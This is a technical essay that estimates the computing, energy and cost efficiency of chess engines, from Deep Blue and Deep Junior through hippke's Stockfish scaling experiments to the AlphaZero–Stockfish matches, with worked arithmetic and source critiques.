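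If Deep Junior searched 3.5 million positions per second, Deep Blue was 57 times as fast at 200 million. The ratio falls to 21 with Deep Junior's advertised 6 million and Deep Blue's match average of 126 million. The ratio of 57 in positions becomes 133 in instructions if each Deep Blue position counts as 10,000 instructions, because the server's 15 billion instructions per second come to only about 4,300 per position at 3.5 million positions per second. On a logarithmic scale, the position counts therefore account for more than half of the hundredfold gain. The rest depends on each Deep Blue position counting as more instructions than a Deep Junior position.

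Only a rough bound is possible for the gain in energy efficiency. If Deep Blue drew between 3.5 and 9.5 kilowatts, as in the invented examples for its host, a hundredfold gain would require Deep Junior's server to run on 35 to 95 watts. That is implausibly little for a server with eight processors, so the gain was probably well below a hundredfold. Any gain would also include six years of progress in chips. Anderson points out that Deep Blue's chips had features 600 nanometres wide when 250 was the state of the art, so some of the energy saving was available in 1997 without any change in software.

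Anderson sketches a much smaller machine, a hand-held chess champion that would weigh 0.6 kilograms and draw 22 watts for three and a half hours from 22 AA batteries. He considered it feasible with parts on sale in late 2003, but nobody had built it. Its power draw would have been 160 to 430 times lower than the same 3.5 to 9.5 kilowatts.

The costs of the two systems don't give a usable ratio, because the $5 million reported for Deep Blue covers a whole research project, while the cost of Deep Junior's server is the price of a finished computer. This would be true even if the server cost $50,000, a hundredth of the Deep Blue figure.

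### Did the two machines play equally well?

All of these ratios assume that Deep Junior was as strong as Deep Blue. The evidence is two six-game matches against Kasparov, nearly six years apart. Deep Blue won its match 3.5–2.5. Against Deep Junior, Kasparov won the first game, lost the third to a blunder and drew the other four, according to Slashdot's *Humans Hold Off the Machines... For Now* (2003). The last two draws were short, ending after 19 and 28 moves in the game scores in HIARCS's *Kasparov-Junior*.

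A performance rating converts such results into Elo. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, defines it as the rating at which a player's expected score would equal the actual score. A 3–3 result puts Deep Junior level with Kasparov, whom HIARCS lists at 2847. Deep Blue's 58 percent puts it above him by:

400 × log10(3.5 ÷ 2.5) = 58 points

If Kasparov was equally strong in both years, Deep Blue performed 58 points better than Deep Junior. Slashdot's *The New (Computer) Chess World Champion* says that around 2005 people expected about 50 points from each doubling of speed. At that rate, Deep Junior would have needed 2.2 times as much computing to match Deep Blue, which reduces the hundredfold gain to about 45-fold.

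The margin of error is much larger than this correction. In matches with this many draws, the standard deviation of a single game's result is about 0.35 points. Over six games, the standard error of the average score per game is 0.35 ÷ √6, or 0.14, which is about 100 Elo points. The standard error of the difference between two such matches is about 140 Elo points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 275 points in each direction. Deep Blue could have been anywhere from 217 Elo points weaker than Deep Junior to 333 points stronger.

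With the slope in Thompson and colleagues' data, 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, the corrected gain is between 4-fold and 790-fold. At 50 points per doubling, it is between 1-fold and 2,000-fold. Both ranges include only the uncertainty from the small number of games, with Deep Blue's 1.5 trillion instructions taken as exact.

Deep Blue may also have had more computing power than it needed. If a doubling was worth 50 points, a machine half as fast would have performed about level with Kasparov, as Deep Junior did. The 1996 match seems to be evidence against this. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, reports that the earlier machine had 256 chips and searched 100 million positions per second. Kasparov beat it 4–2, which puts it 120 points below him. The machine therefore improved by 178 points in a year, and doubling its speed would explain only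 50 to 70 of them. But the 1997 machine also evaluated positions better, so at half speed it would probably still have been stronger than its predecessor. Luck may also account for some of the difference.

Some further evidence supports the view that Deep Junior was strong enough. The newspaper report relayed by Slashdot says that people considered it the better player of the two. Deep Fritz also drew with Kramnik in 2002, probably on similar hardware, and it had qualified for that match by beating Deep Junior over 25 games on identical PCs. Those results make it less likely that Deep Junior's draw with Kasparov was a fluke, but they don't show how strong either program was relative to Deep Blue. According to the website quoted in *Is there any official information about that on the Internet ?*, the organisers of the 25-game contest had invited IBM to enter Deep Blue, and IBM declined.

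## Stockfish 8 on simulated older computers

A LessWrong user called hippke ran an experiment with Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero, to find out how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Because the experiment used one program on ordinary processors, it required neither an estimate for Deep Blue's chips nor a match against Kasparov.

### Kasparov's level on a 486

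For the first experiment, hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran about 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and several older engines. No old computer took part. A slower computer searches fewer nodes in the same time, so a limit on the number of nodes per game can stand in for one. Three conversions then led from the games to a date:

- The results of the games gave a rating for each node limit.
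- Old benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines turned the node limit into MIPS.
- A list of processors turned the MIPS into a calendar year.

At full speed, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, a 1994 desktop processor, reached 70 MIPS at 100 MHz. With modern software, a home computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. hippke estimated Stockfish's greatest lead over the engines of the time at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The factor was only about 30 against engines from around 2000, and it was also smaller on the slowest machines, which can't do much with any algorithm.

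The post estimates an error of perhaps 20 percent in computing power and up to two years in the dates. It mistakenly says that Stockfish drops below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS. In the raw figures that hippke later gave a reader, this happens at about 190 MIPS.

Stockfish had 1 GB of memory throughout. This was another simplification, since hardly any 486 had that much, but hippke thought it shifted the date by less than a year.

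### Nodes per MIPS

The reader had asked whether MIPS were a fair way to compare old and new processors. In reply, hippke listed speeds for Stockfish 9 on an AMD Ryzen 1800 and on a 150 MHz Pentium. Dividing them by the MIPS ratings gives:

Ryzen: 14,377,000 nodes per second ÷ 304,510 MIPS = 47 nodes per second per MIPS

Pentium: 5,626 nodes per second ÷ 282 MIPS = 20 nodes per second per MIPS

The reply swaps these quotients, giving 47.2 for the Pentium and 19.9 for the Ryzen. Its conclusion that Stockfish's lead shrinks slightly still follows from the correct values. The Pentium searches fewer than half as many nodes per MIPS as the Ryzen, so an old computer needs a higher MIPS rating than the first experiment assumed.

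The Ryzen's rating can't be a count of executed instructions. At 3.6 GHz, 304,510 MIPS across eight cores would require each core to complete more than ten instructions per cycle, which is more than it can. General ratings are also a poor guide to chess speed on newer processors. According to rebel13.nl's *Computer Chess Benchmark List*, a 2015 laptop processor scored almost 50 percent higher than a 2009 desktop processor on PassMark, a general benchmark, but ran Stockfish 9 only 5 percent faster.

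### Moving the date to 1997

In a second post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke dropped MIPS and used measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on processors that had cost less than $1,000:

| Processor | Year | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 |

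The ratings started from a published figure of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, where it searched about 777,000 nodes per second. At 40 moves in 15 minutes, it had 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search about 17.5 million nodes. Stockfish then played against a copy of itself with half the time, that copy played one with a quarter of the time, and so on down to 4,300 nodes per move.

This time Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a computer from 1997. PC engines of the day reached that level in about 2006, so Stockfish's lead was about ten years. According to the second post, the first graph had shown a lead of about 15 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* also gives 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. This agreement only partly confirms the date, because both works use the Swedish Chess Computer Association's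 rating list.

The 1997 date is less secure. In the second post's own results, Stockfish has a rating of 2802 at 68,300 nodes per move and 2977 at 136,500, so it reaches 2850 at about 83,000. The post matches 200,000 nodes per second to the year 2000 and 100 million to about 2022. A steady exponential trend between these points reaches 83,000 in 1997, but that is 83,000 nodes per second. The post has apparently treated nodes per move as nodes per second, as if every move took one second. With the correct times, the required speeds are:

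83,000 nodes ÷ 22.5 seconds = 3,700 nodes per second

83,000 nodes ÷ 180 seconds = 460 nodes per second

The first speed is between those of the 386 from 1989 and the Pentium from 1995. The second, for three-minute moves like those in Kasparov's match, is less than half the speed of the 386.

The two experiments agree better than their dates suggest. The raw figures from 2020 include MIPS values of 17,476, 8,738 and 4,369. The second post gives the same numbers as thousands of nodes per move, and the ratings beside them differ by at most 45 points. One MIPS therefore corresponded to about 1,000 nodes per move, which is right for the Ryzen at 22.5 seconds a move (47 × 22.5 = 1,060) but too high for the Pentium by a factor of 2.4. Correcting this raises the requirement from 68 to about 160 MIPS. If speeds double every 18 months, the date moves nearly two years later, to about 1996, which is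 still ten years before PC engines caught up.

The measured speeds have large errors. The 75 MHz Pentium in the table is faster than the 150 MHz Pentium in hippke's earlier reply, even though the two used consecutive versions of Stockfish. hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" for most years. A rating of 2850 from games between engines also may not be equivalent to Kasparov's 2850, which he earned against people.

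### What a doubling of nodes is worth

The 83,000-node figure also depends on how much strength Stockfish lost with each halving of its nodes. The gain from doubling the nodes varies greatly with the starting point, though programmers often assume it is about 70 Elo points. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had measured this gain for Houdini 3, another strong engine, by playing it against itself with half the nodes. The table compares his results with hippke's for Stockfish 8, whose node counts differ slightly from the rounded ones.

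| Nodes per move | Elo gain, Houdini 3 | Elo gain, Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
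| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 to 16 million | not measured | 14 |

Laskos summarised the Houdini results in a rule of thumb, where N is the number of nodes per move before the doubling:

Elo gain ≈ 18,100 ÷ (ln N)²

For N = 1 million this gives 95 points, close to the measured 93.

The Houdini figures are more reliable. They come from 5,000 games per doubling at low node counts and about 1,000 at the highest. The Stockfish figures fluctuate, and hippke played only 100 games per doubling in the upper half of the range. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points per game, 100 games give a standard error of about 25 Elo points, so a measured gain of 14 could reflect a true gain of anywhere from zero to 60.

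Tests by Stockfish's developers also suggest that the highest gains in hippke's list are too small. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) collects results in which eight processor threads beat one thread by 327 rating points in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move. One thread with eight times as long beat the eight threads by 66 points, so eight times as much time was worth about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. These tests used other versions of Stockfish, and matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate rating differences, but the gap between these results and hippke's is large.

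If Stockfish 8 had lost as many points as Houdini did at each halving, its rating would have fallen from 3302 to 2850 at about 500,000 nodes per move instead of 83,000. At 22.5 seconds per move, that is 22,000 nodes per second, which the measured processors reached in about 1997. So the second post's date may be right, but not for the reason it gives.

Part of the decline in the value of a doubling comes from the rating formula. H. G. Muller points out in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that stronger engines draw more of their games, and draws pull the calculated difference towards zero. With draws included, Houdini's gain falls from 303 points at the lowest doubling (2,000 to 4,000 nodes) to 78 at the highest. Without them, it falls from 416 to 247.

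### An old engine on a new computer

The reverse experiment, running old software on new hardware, was harder to do. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. hippke instead used Rebel 6, a commercial engine from the mid-1990s that could. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in an overnight run, which shows that Rebel was weaker but not by how much.

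A longer run on a rented server matched Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13, each with one thread and 128 MB of memory and without opening books or endgame tables. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which hippke converted into a rating gap of 941 ± 63 points. Subtracting that gap from Stockfish's listed rating of 3630 gives Rebel a rating of 2689 on the modern machine, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

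The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern computer was 1,215 points. Faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, or 23 percent, and hippke credited the other 77 percent to algorithms. The hardware's contribution looks small for what the post calls a 200-fold increase in computing.

Rebel's computing per move may have increased by much less than 200 times. A server core ran Stockfish at 1.5 million nodes per second, about 200 times as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium if speed grows with the clock. But the time limit of 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds a move allowed only 2.1 seconds per move. If the games behind Rebel's old rating allowed three minutes per move, Rebel had only 200 × 2.1 ÷ 180 = 2.3 times as much computing per move as before. Stockfish also searched only about 3.2 million nodes per move, while hippke gives 17.5 million as the basis for its 3630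 rating. Both engines' ratings in this match are therefore probably too high, and the 23 percent should not count as a measurement of how much 200 times faster hardware helps.

Two engines can be compared without rating lists by finding the node counts at which they play equally well. hippke found that Rebel 6 with 16 million nodes per move played about as well as Stockfish 13 with 20,000. On one laptop, these searches took 21 seconds and 0.026 seconds per move, so Stockfish 13 was about 800 times as efficient in both nodes and time.

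Another match compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to equal the newer one, but good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast in those years. Eight times the computing raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, which was half of the 379 points between the versions on a public rating list, or 30 percent of the 631 points in Stockfish's own tests. These results don't fit together well. If the first three doublings of computing gained 189 points, the two from eightfold to 32-fold would have to gain at least 190 to close the gap, although later doublings should gain less. All these games were fast, at 30 seconds or less.

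### Why the two directions differ

The reverse experiments answered a question from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wanted evidence on how quickly software improves. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Rating lists make it easy to separate the first two, but they don't show the third.

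Christiano therefore proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the new engine gets just enough computing power to equal it. This measures improvement at the task the old programmers designed their engine for, though it understates what software could achieve on slow computers if nobody works on them any more. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets as much computing power as it needs to equal it. This also counts the gains from adapting software to newer hardware. In his invented example, the new engine needs 1 percent of the old hardware's computing power in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's in the second.

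The two results would differ even without any adaptation, because a doubling adds fewer Elo points at higher node counts. Suppose better software adds 312 Elo points at every speed. At 64,000 nodes per move, where Houdini gained 156 points from a doubling, this equals two doublings, or four times the nodes. At 4 million nodes, where a doubling gained 78 points, it equals four doublings, or 16 times the nodes. The same software improvement thus gives a larger efficiency gain at a higher level of play.

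The measurements fit this pattern. Christiano later concluded from graphs hippke sent him that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. At the level Rebel reaches on modern hardware, it needed 800 times as much compute as Stockfish. These comparisons use different pairs of engines, so the ratio between 50 and 800 doesn't cleanly measure adaptation. Christiano similarly concluded that hardware looks more important to progress if the target is the play of 1995, and software looks more important if it is the play of 2015, which the old engines could hardly reach at any speed.

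One reader of Christiano's question pointed out that old engines used much less memory than modern ones, which rely on a large table of stored positions, so a fair test would have to reduce memory as well as speed. Christiano shared this concern, but hippke reported that the size of the table changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Memory is a bigger problem for the versions of Stockfish with neural networks, which one reader thought needed more than a 1997 computer had.

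Another reader objected that the strongest programs rely on neural networks that nobody could have trained on old hardware, so a comparison of playing speeds would miss most of the progress. Christiano didn't accept that neural networks make other software irrelevant as evidence, but he preferred a version of Stockfish without a neural network. Another objection was that chess advanced through many small tricks and might not resemble fields with sudden breakthroughs. Christiano answered that machine learning also advances largely through small tricks.

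It is unclear how much faster the hardware became. In a 2010 forum thread, *harware vs software advances*, Robert Hyatt put the gain since 1995 at 1,000-fold. His program Crafty had searched 30,000 nodes per second on a 133 MHz Pentium and by 2010 reached about 30 million on a six-core processor. Don Dailey, the author of Komodo, estimated a 100-fold gain from an unchanged copy of Rebel running on one core. Most of the difference comes from the number of cores, because Crafty on a single core was only 167 times as fast as in 1995. Dailey objected that Crafty's code had changed over those 15 years, so its speed included software improvements. Hyatt replied that Rebel had not been written for modern processors, and Dailey conceded that 200-fold was probably closer.

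Hyatt had also recommended testing in both directions and expected the answers to be far apart.

### Cycles, energy and price per node

On the 500 MHz Pentium III, Stockfish 8 took about 3,900 clock cycles per node. The commercial program in Deep Blue's test games took roughly 510 to 1,290 on a related processor, if the reported hardware is right. Any efficiency gain by Stockfish over that program would therefore be three to eight times smaller when measured in cycles than in nodes. Some of the extra cycles may come from running Stockfish on a processor it had not been tuned for.

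The $1,000 price limit sets an upper bound on the cost per node searched. Over four years of continuous use, the Pentium III would search 16 trillion nodes, at up to $62 per trillion. The AMD 5950X would search about 9,000 trillion, at up to 11 cents per trillion. These costs exclude electricity and the rest of the computer.

The experiments include no power figures, so the wattages here are invented for illustration. A Pentium III that drew 30 watts would use 236 microjoules per node, and a 5950X that drew 100 watts would use 1.4. The newer processor would be about 170 times as efficient with the same program, but it would still use about three times as much energy per node as one of Deep Blue's chips did at full speed in 1997.

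## AlphaZero against Stockfish: one match in four units

DeepMind played AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 in two matches. AlphaZero won the first, a 100-game match in 2017, without losing a game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported a second match of 1,000 games, gave slower search speeds and described the hardware more precisely.

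| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish, positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

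According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, the 2017 speeds came from the starting position only, while the 2018 speeds are averages over whole games, so the lower 2018 figures don't necessarily mean slower machines. Both programs had the same time limits in each match, so the ratio of their speeds is roughly the ratio of their totals.

AlphaZero searched 875 times fewer positions than Stockfish in 2017 and 1,000 times fewer in 2018. VentureBeat quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calling AlphaZero "a thousand times more efficient in terms of the amount of brute force calculation". That is true of positions but not necessarily of calculation. No plausible change in how positions are counted would reverse which engine searched more, since even the gap between normal search and perft is only about thirtyfold.

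### The arithmetic of one evaluation

AlphaZero's network is convolutional. Each layer consists of channels, grids with one value per square, and calculates each value from a 3 × 3 patch of squares across all the channels of the previous layer. The input has 119 channels. Each board position takes 14 (six for each side's pieces and two for repetitions), and the network receives the last eight positions, which makes 112. The other seven contain the side to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

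Chessprogramming wiki describes the rest of the network. An input convolution turns the 119 channels into 256. After that come 19 residual blocks, each of which has two convolutions with 256 filters and adds its input back to its result. The network then splits into a policy head, which rates the moves, and a value head, which estimates the result of the game. One convolution inside a block costs:

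64 squares × 9 × 256 × 256 = 37.7 million multiply-adds, or 75.5 million operations

The same calculation for every layer gives:

| Part of the network | Operations, in millions |
|---|---|
| Input convolution, 119 to 256 channels | 35 |
| 38 convolutions in the residual blocks | 2,869 |
| Policy head, first convolution | 75 |
| Policy head, final convolution to 73 channels | 22 |
| Value head | 0.07 |
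| Total | 3,001 |

One evaluation therefore takes about 3 billion operations. The 73 output channels give a probability for each of 64 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program discards the illegal ones, which are the majority in any position. If the final policy convolution uses 1 × 1 filters instead of 3 × 3, the total falls by less than one percent. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists 20 residual blocks, perhaps because it counts the input convolution as one. If the network did have a twentieth block, the total would rise by 5 percent.

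Multiplying by the speed gives the rate during play:

80,000 × 3.0 billion = 240 trillion operations per second in 2017

60,000 × 3.0 billion = 180 trillion operations per second in 2018

This assumes the network evaluated every position AlphaZero counted. A few simulations end in checkmate or a draw, which the program scores by the rules without the network. If the program also reused stored evaluations and counted them again, the true rate would be lower.

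### How busy the TPUs were

The hardware provides a check. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the first-generation TPU as a grid of 256 × 256 units, each of which does one multiply-add per clock cycle on 8-bit integers. At 700 MHz, its peak rate is:

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

Four TPUs have a peak of 368 trillion operations per second, enough for about 123,000 evaluations per second. AlphaZero used 65 percent of that peak in 2017 and 49 percent in 2018.

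These are high percentages for a chip whose utilisation varied widely. Jouppi and colleagues measured two convolutional networks on it, and one reached 86 trillion operations per second while the other reached 14 trillion. One of the two was from AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, but they don't identify which. It was almost certainly the faster one, because that network used each weight 2,888 times per batch of eight inputs, or 361 times per input, which matches the 361 points on a Go board.

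AlphaZero's network suits the chip for the same reasons. The slower network had layers with too few channels to fill the grid, while 256 channels fill it exactly. The remaining difficulty is memory. The network has about 23.5 million weights, or 23.5 megabytes at 8 bits each. The TPU reads weights from separate memory chips at 34 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the network takes at least:

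23.5 million bytes ÷ 34 billion bytes per second = 0.69 milliseconds

In 2017 each TPU evaluated 20,000 positions per second, or one every 0.05 milliseconds. To do this, it had to evaluate at least 14 positions per pass, and it would need about 21 per pass to reach its peak. AlphaZero therefore had to choose each position in a batch before it knew the results of the others. It probably evaluated some positions that a sequential search would have skipped, much as Deep Blue's parallel search wasted some of its chips' work.

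### Eight-bit integers and FLOP

Programmers usually train networks with floating-point numbers, then round the weights to small integers for the TPU, a step called quantization. The TPU runs at half speed if either the weights or the values passed between layers have 16 bits, and at quarter speed if both do. Four TPUs could evaluate at most 61,000 positions per second at half speed and 31,000 at quarter speed. The 2017 figure of 80,000 exceeds both limits, so AlphaZero must have used 8-bit integers throughout, provided that the network evaluated every position. The 2018 figure of 60,000 would be possible at half speed, but only if the TPUs ran at 98 percent of their peak in that mode.

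Calling these operations FLOP makes AlphaZero's computation look more energy-intensive than it was. Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplication can use a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and an integer addition a thirteenth of the energy of a floating-point addition. At those ratios, the 240 trillion operations would use as much energy as roughly 18 to 40 trillion 16-bit FLOP.

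The FLOP label also affects comparisons with ordinary processors. Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU against Intel's Haswell server processor, which has a peak of 2.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers but 1.3 trillion in floating-point. One TPU's integer peak is 35 times the Haswell's. Calling the TPU's operations FLOP and dividing by the Haswell's floating-point peak doubles the ratio to 71.

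Forum posts also used figures for the wrong chip. One on Lichess multiplied the 45 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) of a second-generation TPU by four and credited AlphaZero with 180 TFLOPS. This equals the 180 trillion operations of the 2018 match only by coincidence. matthewlai (2018), a member of the AlphaZero team, confirmed in the post *Alphazero news* that the program played on first-generation chips.

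### Stockfish's instructions

For Stockfish, the natural count is instructions. In 2018 it ran on two Intel Xeon processors of the Broadwell generation with 22 cores each at 2.2 GHz, according to Chessprogramming wiki:

44 × 2.2 billion = 97 billion cycles per second

97 billion ÷ 60 million = about 1,600 cycles per position

This is in line with the speeds hippke collected. Stockfish 9 took about 2,000 cycles per position on a Ryzen, and Stockfish 8 took 3,900 on the much older Pentium III.

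On the assumption that Stockfish averaged one to two instructions per cycle, it executed 97 to 194 billion instructions per second, or 1,600 to 3,200 per position. An average of half an instruction per cycle would halve the lower figures, and three would raise the upper figures by half. A processor may also run above its listed clock speed.

The 2017 match is harder to estimate because a core can often run two threads at once. Muller (2017), in *Alpha Zero plays chess*, wondered whether the 64 threads were running on 32 cores. At 2.2 GHz, 32 cores would give 70 billion cycles per second and 64 would give 141 billion. At the 2018 figure of 1,600 cycles per position, searching 70 million positions per second would take 113 billion cycles per second. This is between the two totals, so it doesn't show how many cores were used.

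### A thousand times more, or a thousand times fewer

Dividing AlphaZero's arithmetic by Stockfish's instructions for 2018 gives:

180 trillion ÷ 194 billion = 930

180 trillion ÷ 97 billion = 1,860

On this count, AlphaZero did about a thousand to two thousand times as much work per second as Stockfish, although it searched a thousandth as many positions. The 2017 figures give a similar range of 1,060 to 2,120, using the 2018 figure for Stockfish's work per position. An error in the instructions per cycle can't reverse the result, because even at four instructions per cycle, AlphaZero would have done more than 450 times as much work per second.

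However, the division has an operation on one side and an instruction on the other, and an instruction can contain many operations. A Haswell processor's peak of 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations comes from 18 cores at 2.3 GHz, which is about 63 operations per core in every cycle. Stockfish can't use most of this capacity, because it does little arithmetic. AlphaZero's network could. Imitating the TPUs on such a processor would take at least:

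180 trillion ÷ 63 = 2.9 trillion cycles per second

This figure is the TPU version of the instruction equivalent that Hsu calculated for Deep Blue's chips. It is about 30 times the 97 billion cycles that Stockfish used, and corresponds to 1,300 cores at 2.2 GHz.

In practice the imitation would be slower still. A server with two Haswell processors ran the network that is probably AlphaGo 80 times as fast after Jouppi and colleagues added four TPUs. Without TPUs, AlphaZero might therefore have searched about 60,000 ÷ 80 = 750 positions per second on similar processors.

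Counting each machine's own instructions reverses the result. A single TPU instruction can make the grid carry out a whole matrix multiplication. The average instruction takes 10 to 20 cycles, so at 700 MHz a TPU executes 35 to 70 million per second. Four TPUs execute 140 to 280 million per second, and Stockfish's processors execute 350 to 1,400 times as many.

This leaves out the ordinary processor cores in AlphaZero's machine. matthewlai writes that they were there only because the team's machine came with them, and that most were idle during play. Even if 20 of the 44 cores had been fully busy, they would have executed fewer than half as many instructions as Stockfish, assuming the same number of instructions per cycle.

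Depending on the count used, AlphaZero's compute was about a thousand times larger than Stockfish's, 30 times larger, or several hundred times smaller. All three counts loosely measure operations or instructions, and published comparisons rarely specify which they use. The arithmetic count is the most useful for the neural network because it doesn't depend on how much arithmetic a manufacturer builds into each instruction.

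### Watts

Jouppi and colleagues measured the power of a server with two Haswell processors and a TPU server with two Haswell processors and four TPUs. These servers are close stand-ins for the match machines. Stockfish's Xeons were one generation newer and had 44 cores instead of 36.

| What the total includes | AlphaZero's stand-in, watts | Stockfish's stand-in, watts | AlphaZero ÷ Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
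| Main chips, measured | 160 | 290 | 0.55 |
| Whole server, measured | 384 | 455 | 0.84 |
| Whole server, fully loaded with the probable AlphaGo network | 472 | 455 | 1.04 |
| Main chips, rated | 300 | 290 | 1.03 |
| Whole server, rated | 861 | 504 | 1.7 |

Counting the whole server under load, AlphaZero and Stockfish drew power within about 20 percent of each other. At one minute per move, as in 2017, each used 23,000 to 28,000 joules per move, or less than 0.01 kilowatt-hours. Their power draw was also close to the 480 watts of Deep Blue's 480 chess chips, excluding its host computer.

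The two engines used nearly the same energy because AlphaZero did a thousand times as many operations as Stockfish did instructions, and each operation took about a thousandth of the energy of an instruction. At the measured 384 watts, AlphaZero's server used about 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in 2018. Stockfish's used 2,300 to 4,700 picojoules per instruction. Per position, AlphaZero used 6.4 millijoules and Stockfish 7.6 microjoules.

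AlphaZero used much less energy than Stockfish if we count only the main chips, but much more if we use the rated power of the whole server. Rated power is the maximum the electricity supply must be ready to deliver, so it is a poor measure of consumption. The TPU server drew less than half of its rated power.

The power figure for the loaded AlphaGo server is probably too high for AlphaZero. AlphaGo's CPUs ran at 69 percent of their server's full power because they had to keep the TPUs supplied with data, whereas most of AlphaZero's CPUs were idle. The TPUs' utilisation makes little difference to the estimate, because a TPU server at 10 percent load still used 88 percent of its full power.

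For the 2017 match, the energy comparison depends more on how many cores ran Stockfish's threads than on where the boundary is drawn. If power scales with the number of cores, 32 Haswell cores draw about 400 watts and 64 draw about 810. If Stockfish ran on 32 cores, the two machines again used nearly the same energy. If it ran on 64, AlphaZero used about half as much energy as Stockfish.

An anonymous poster in the Lichess thread *AlphaZero is a hoax.... (READ)* argued against giving both sides equal arithmetic. The poster wrote that giving Stockfish thousands of cores would be ridiculous because that cluster would cost far more and use far more power than four TPUs. The measurements support this, since the 1,300 cores needed to imitate AlphaZero's arithmetic would fill 36 Haswell servers and draw about 16 kilowatts, more than 40 times as much as the TPU server.

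### Dollars

Money is the weakest of the four units because first-generation TPUs had no market price. Google built them for its own data centres, and Jouppi and colleagues couldn't publish what the company paid for its chips. They used power as a stand-in for cost because it correlates with the total cost of owning a server. By that method, the cost ratio equals the energy ratio, and the two machines cost about the same to run.

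The area of the chips also suggests similar manufacturing costs. A TPU is at most half the size of a Haswell processor, so four TPUs contain no more silicon than two Haswells. Muller likewise judged that a TPU had no more transistors than a top processor and used no more power. But neither comparison includes the cost of designing the TPU, whereas the price of an Intel processor covers Intel's design work and profit.

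Alternatively, the TPUs can be replaced with graphics cards (GPUs), which people could buy. DeepMind (2018) described a first-generation TPU as similar in speed to an Nvidia Titan V, but warned that the architectures are not directly comparable. On that basis, four Titan Vs would replace the four TPUs. Posters in *Alphazero news* equated two TPUs with one newer Nvidia card, the RTX 2080 Ti, which would reduce the total to two cards.

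Suppose a server with 44 cores costs $20,000 and each GPU costs $3,000. These prices are invented, though another poster in the thread also guessed $20,000 for each side, and thought the two approaches to chess might be about equal at that price. AlphaZero's machine is Stockfish's server plus four GPUs:

($20,000 + 4 × $3,000) ÷ $20,000 = 1.6

AlphaZero always costs more on this count, whatever the prices, because its machine contains everything that Stockfish's does. But it didn't need most of the 44 cores. With a $5,000 host instead, the ratio becomes:

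($5,000 + 4 × $3,000) ÷ $20,000 = 0.85

Over four years of continuous use, the three machines cost 91, 57 and 49 cents an hour. Their cost ranking depends on the host, which contributed little to AlphaZero's play.

Rental cost has a similar break-even point. Excluding AlphaZero's host, four GPUs cost as much to rent as 44 cores when one GPU rents for 11 times the price of one core. AlphaZero is cheaper if the ratio is lower. A rental price also includes the owner's profit and depends on demand from other customers, so it can change while the computation stays the same.

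All of these costs cover play only and exclude the 5,000 TPUs that generated AlphaZero's training games.

### From equal time to equal strength

The ratios so far compare a winner with a loser, so they still need adjusting to equal strength. In 2018 DeepMind also played matches in which Stockfish kept its full time and AlphaZero had less. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, and chess24 reports that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. The two are therefore equally strong when Stockfish has somewhere between 10 and 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

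| Unit | AlphaZero compared with Stockfish, equal time | Equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1,000 times fewer | 10,000 to 30,000 times fewer |
| Operations against instructions | 930 to 1,860 times more | 31 to 190 times more |
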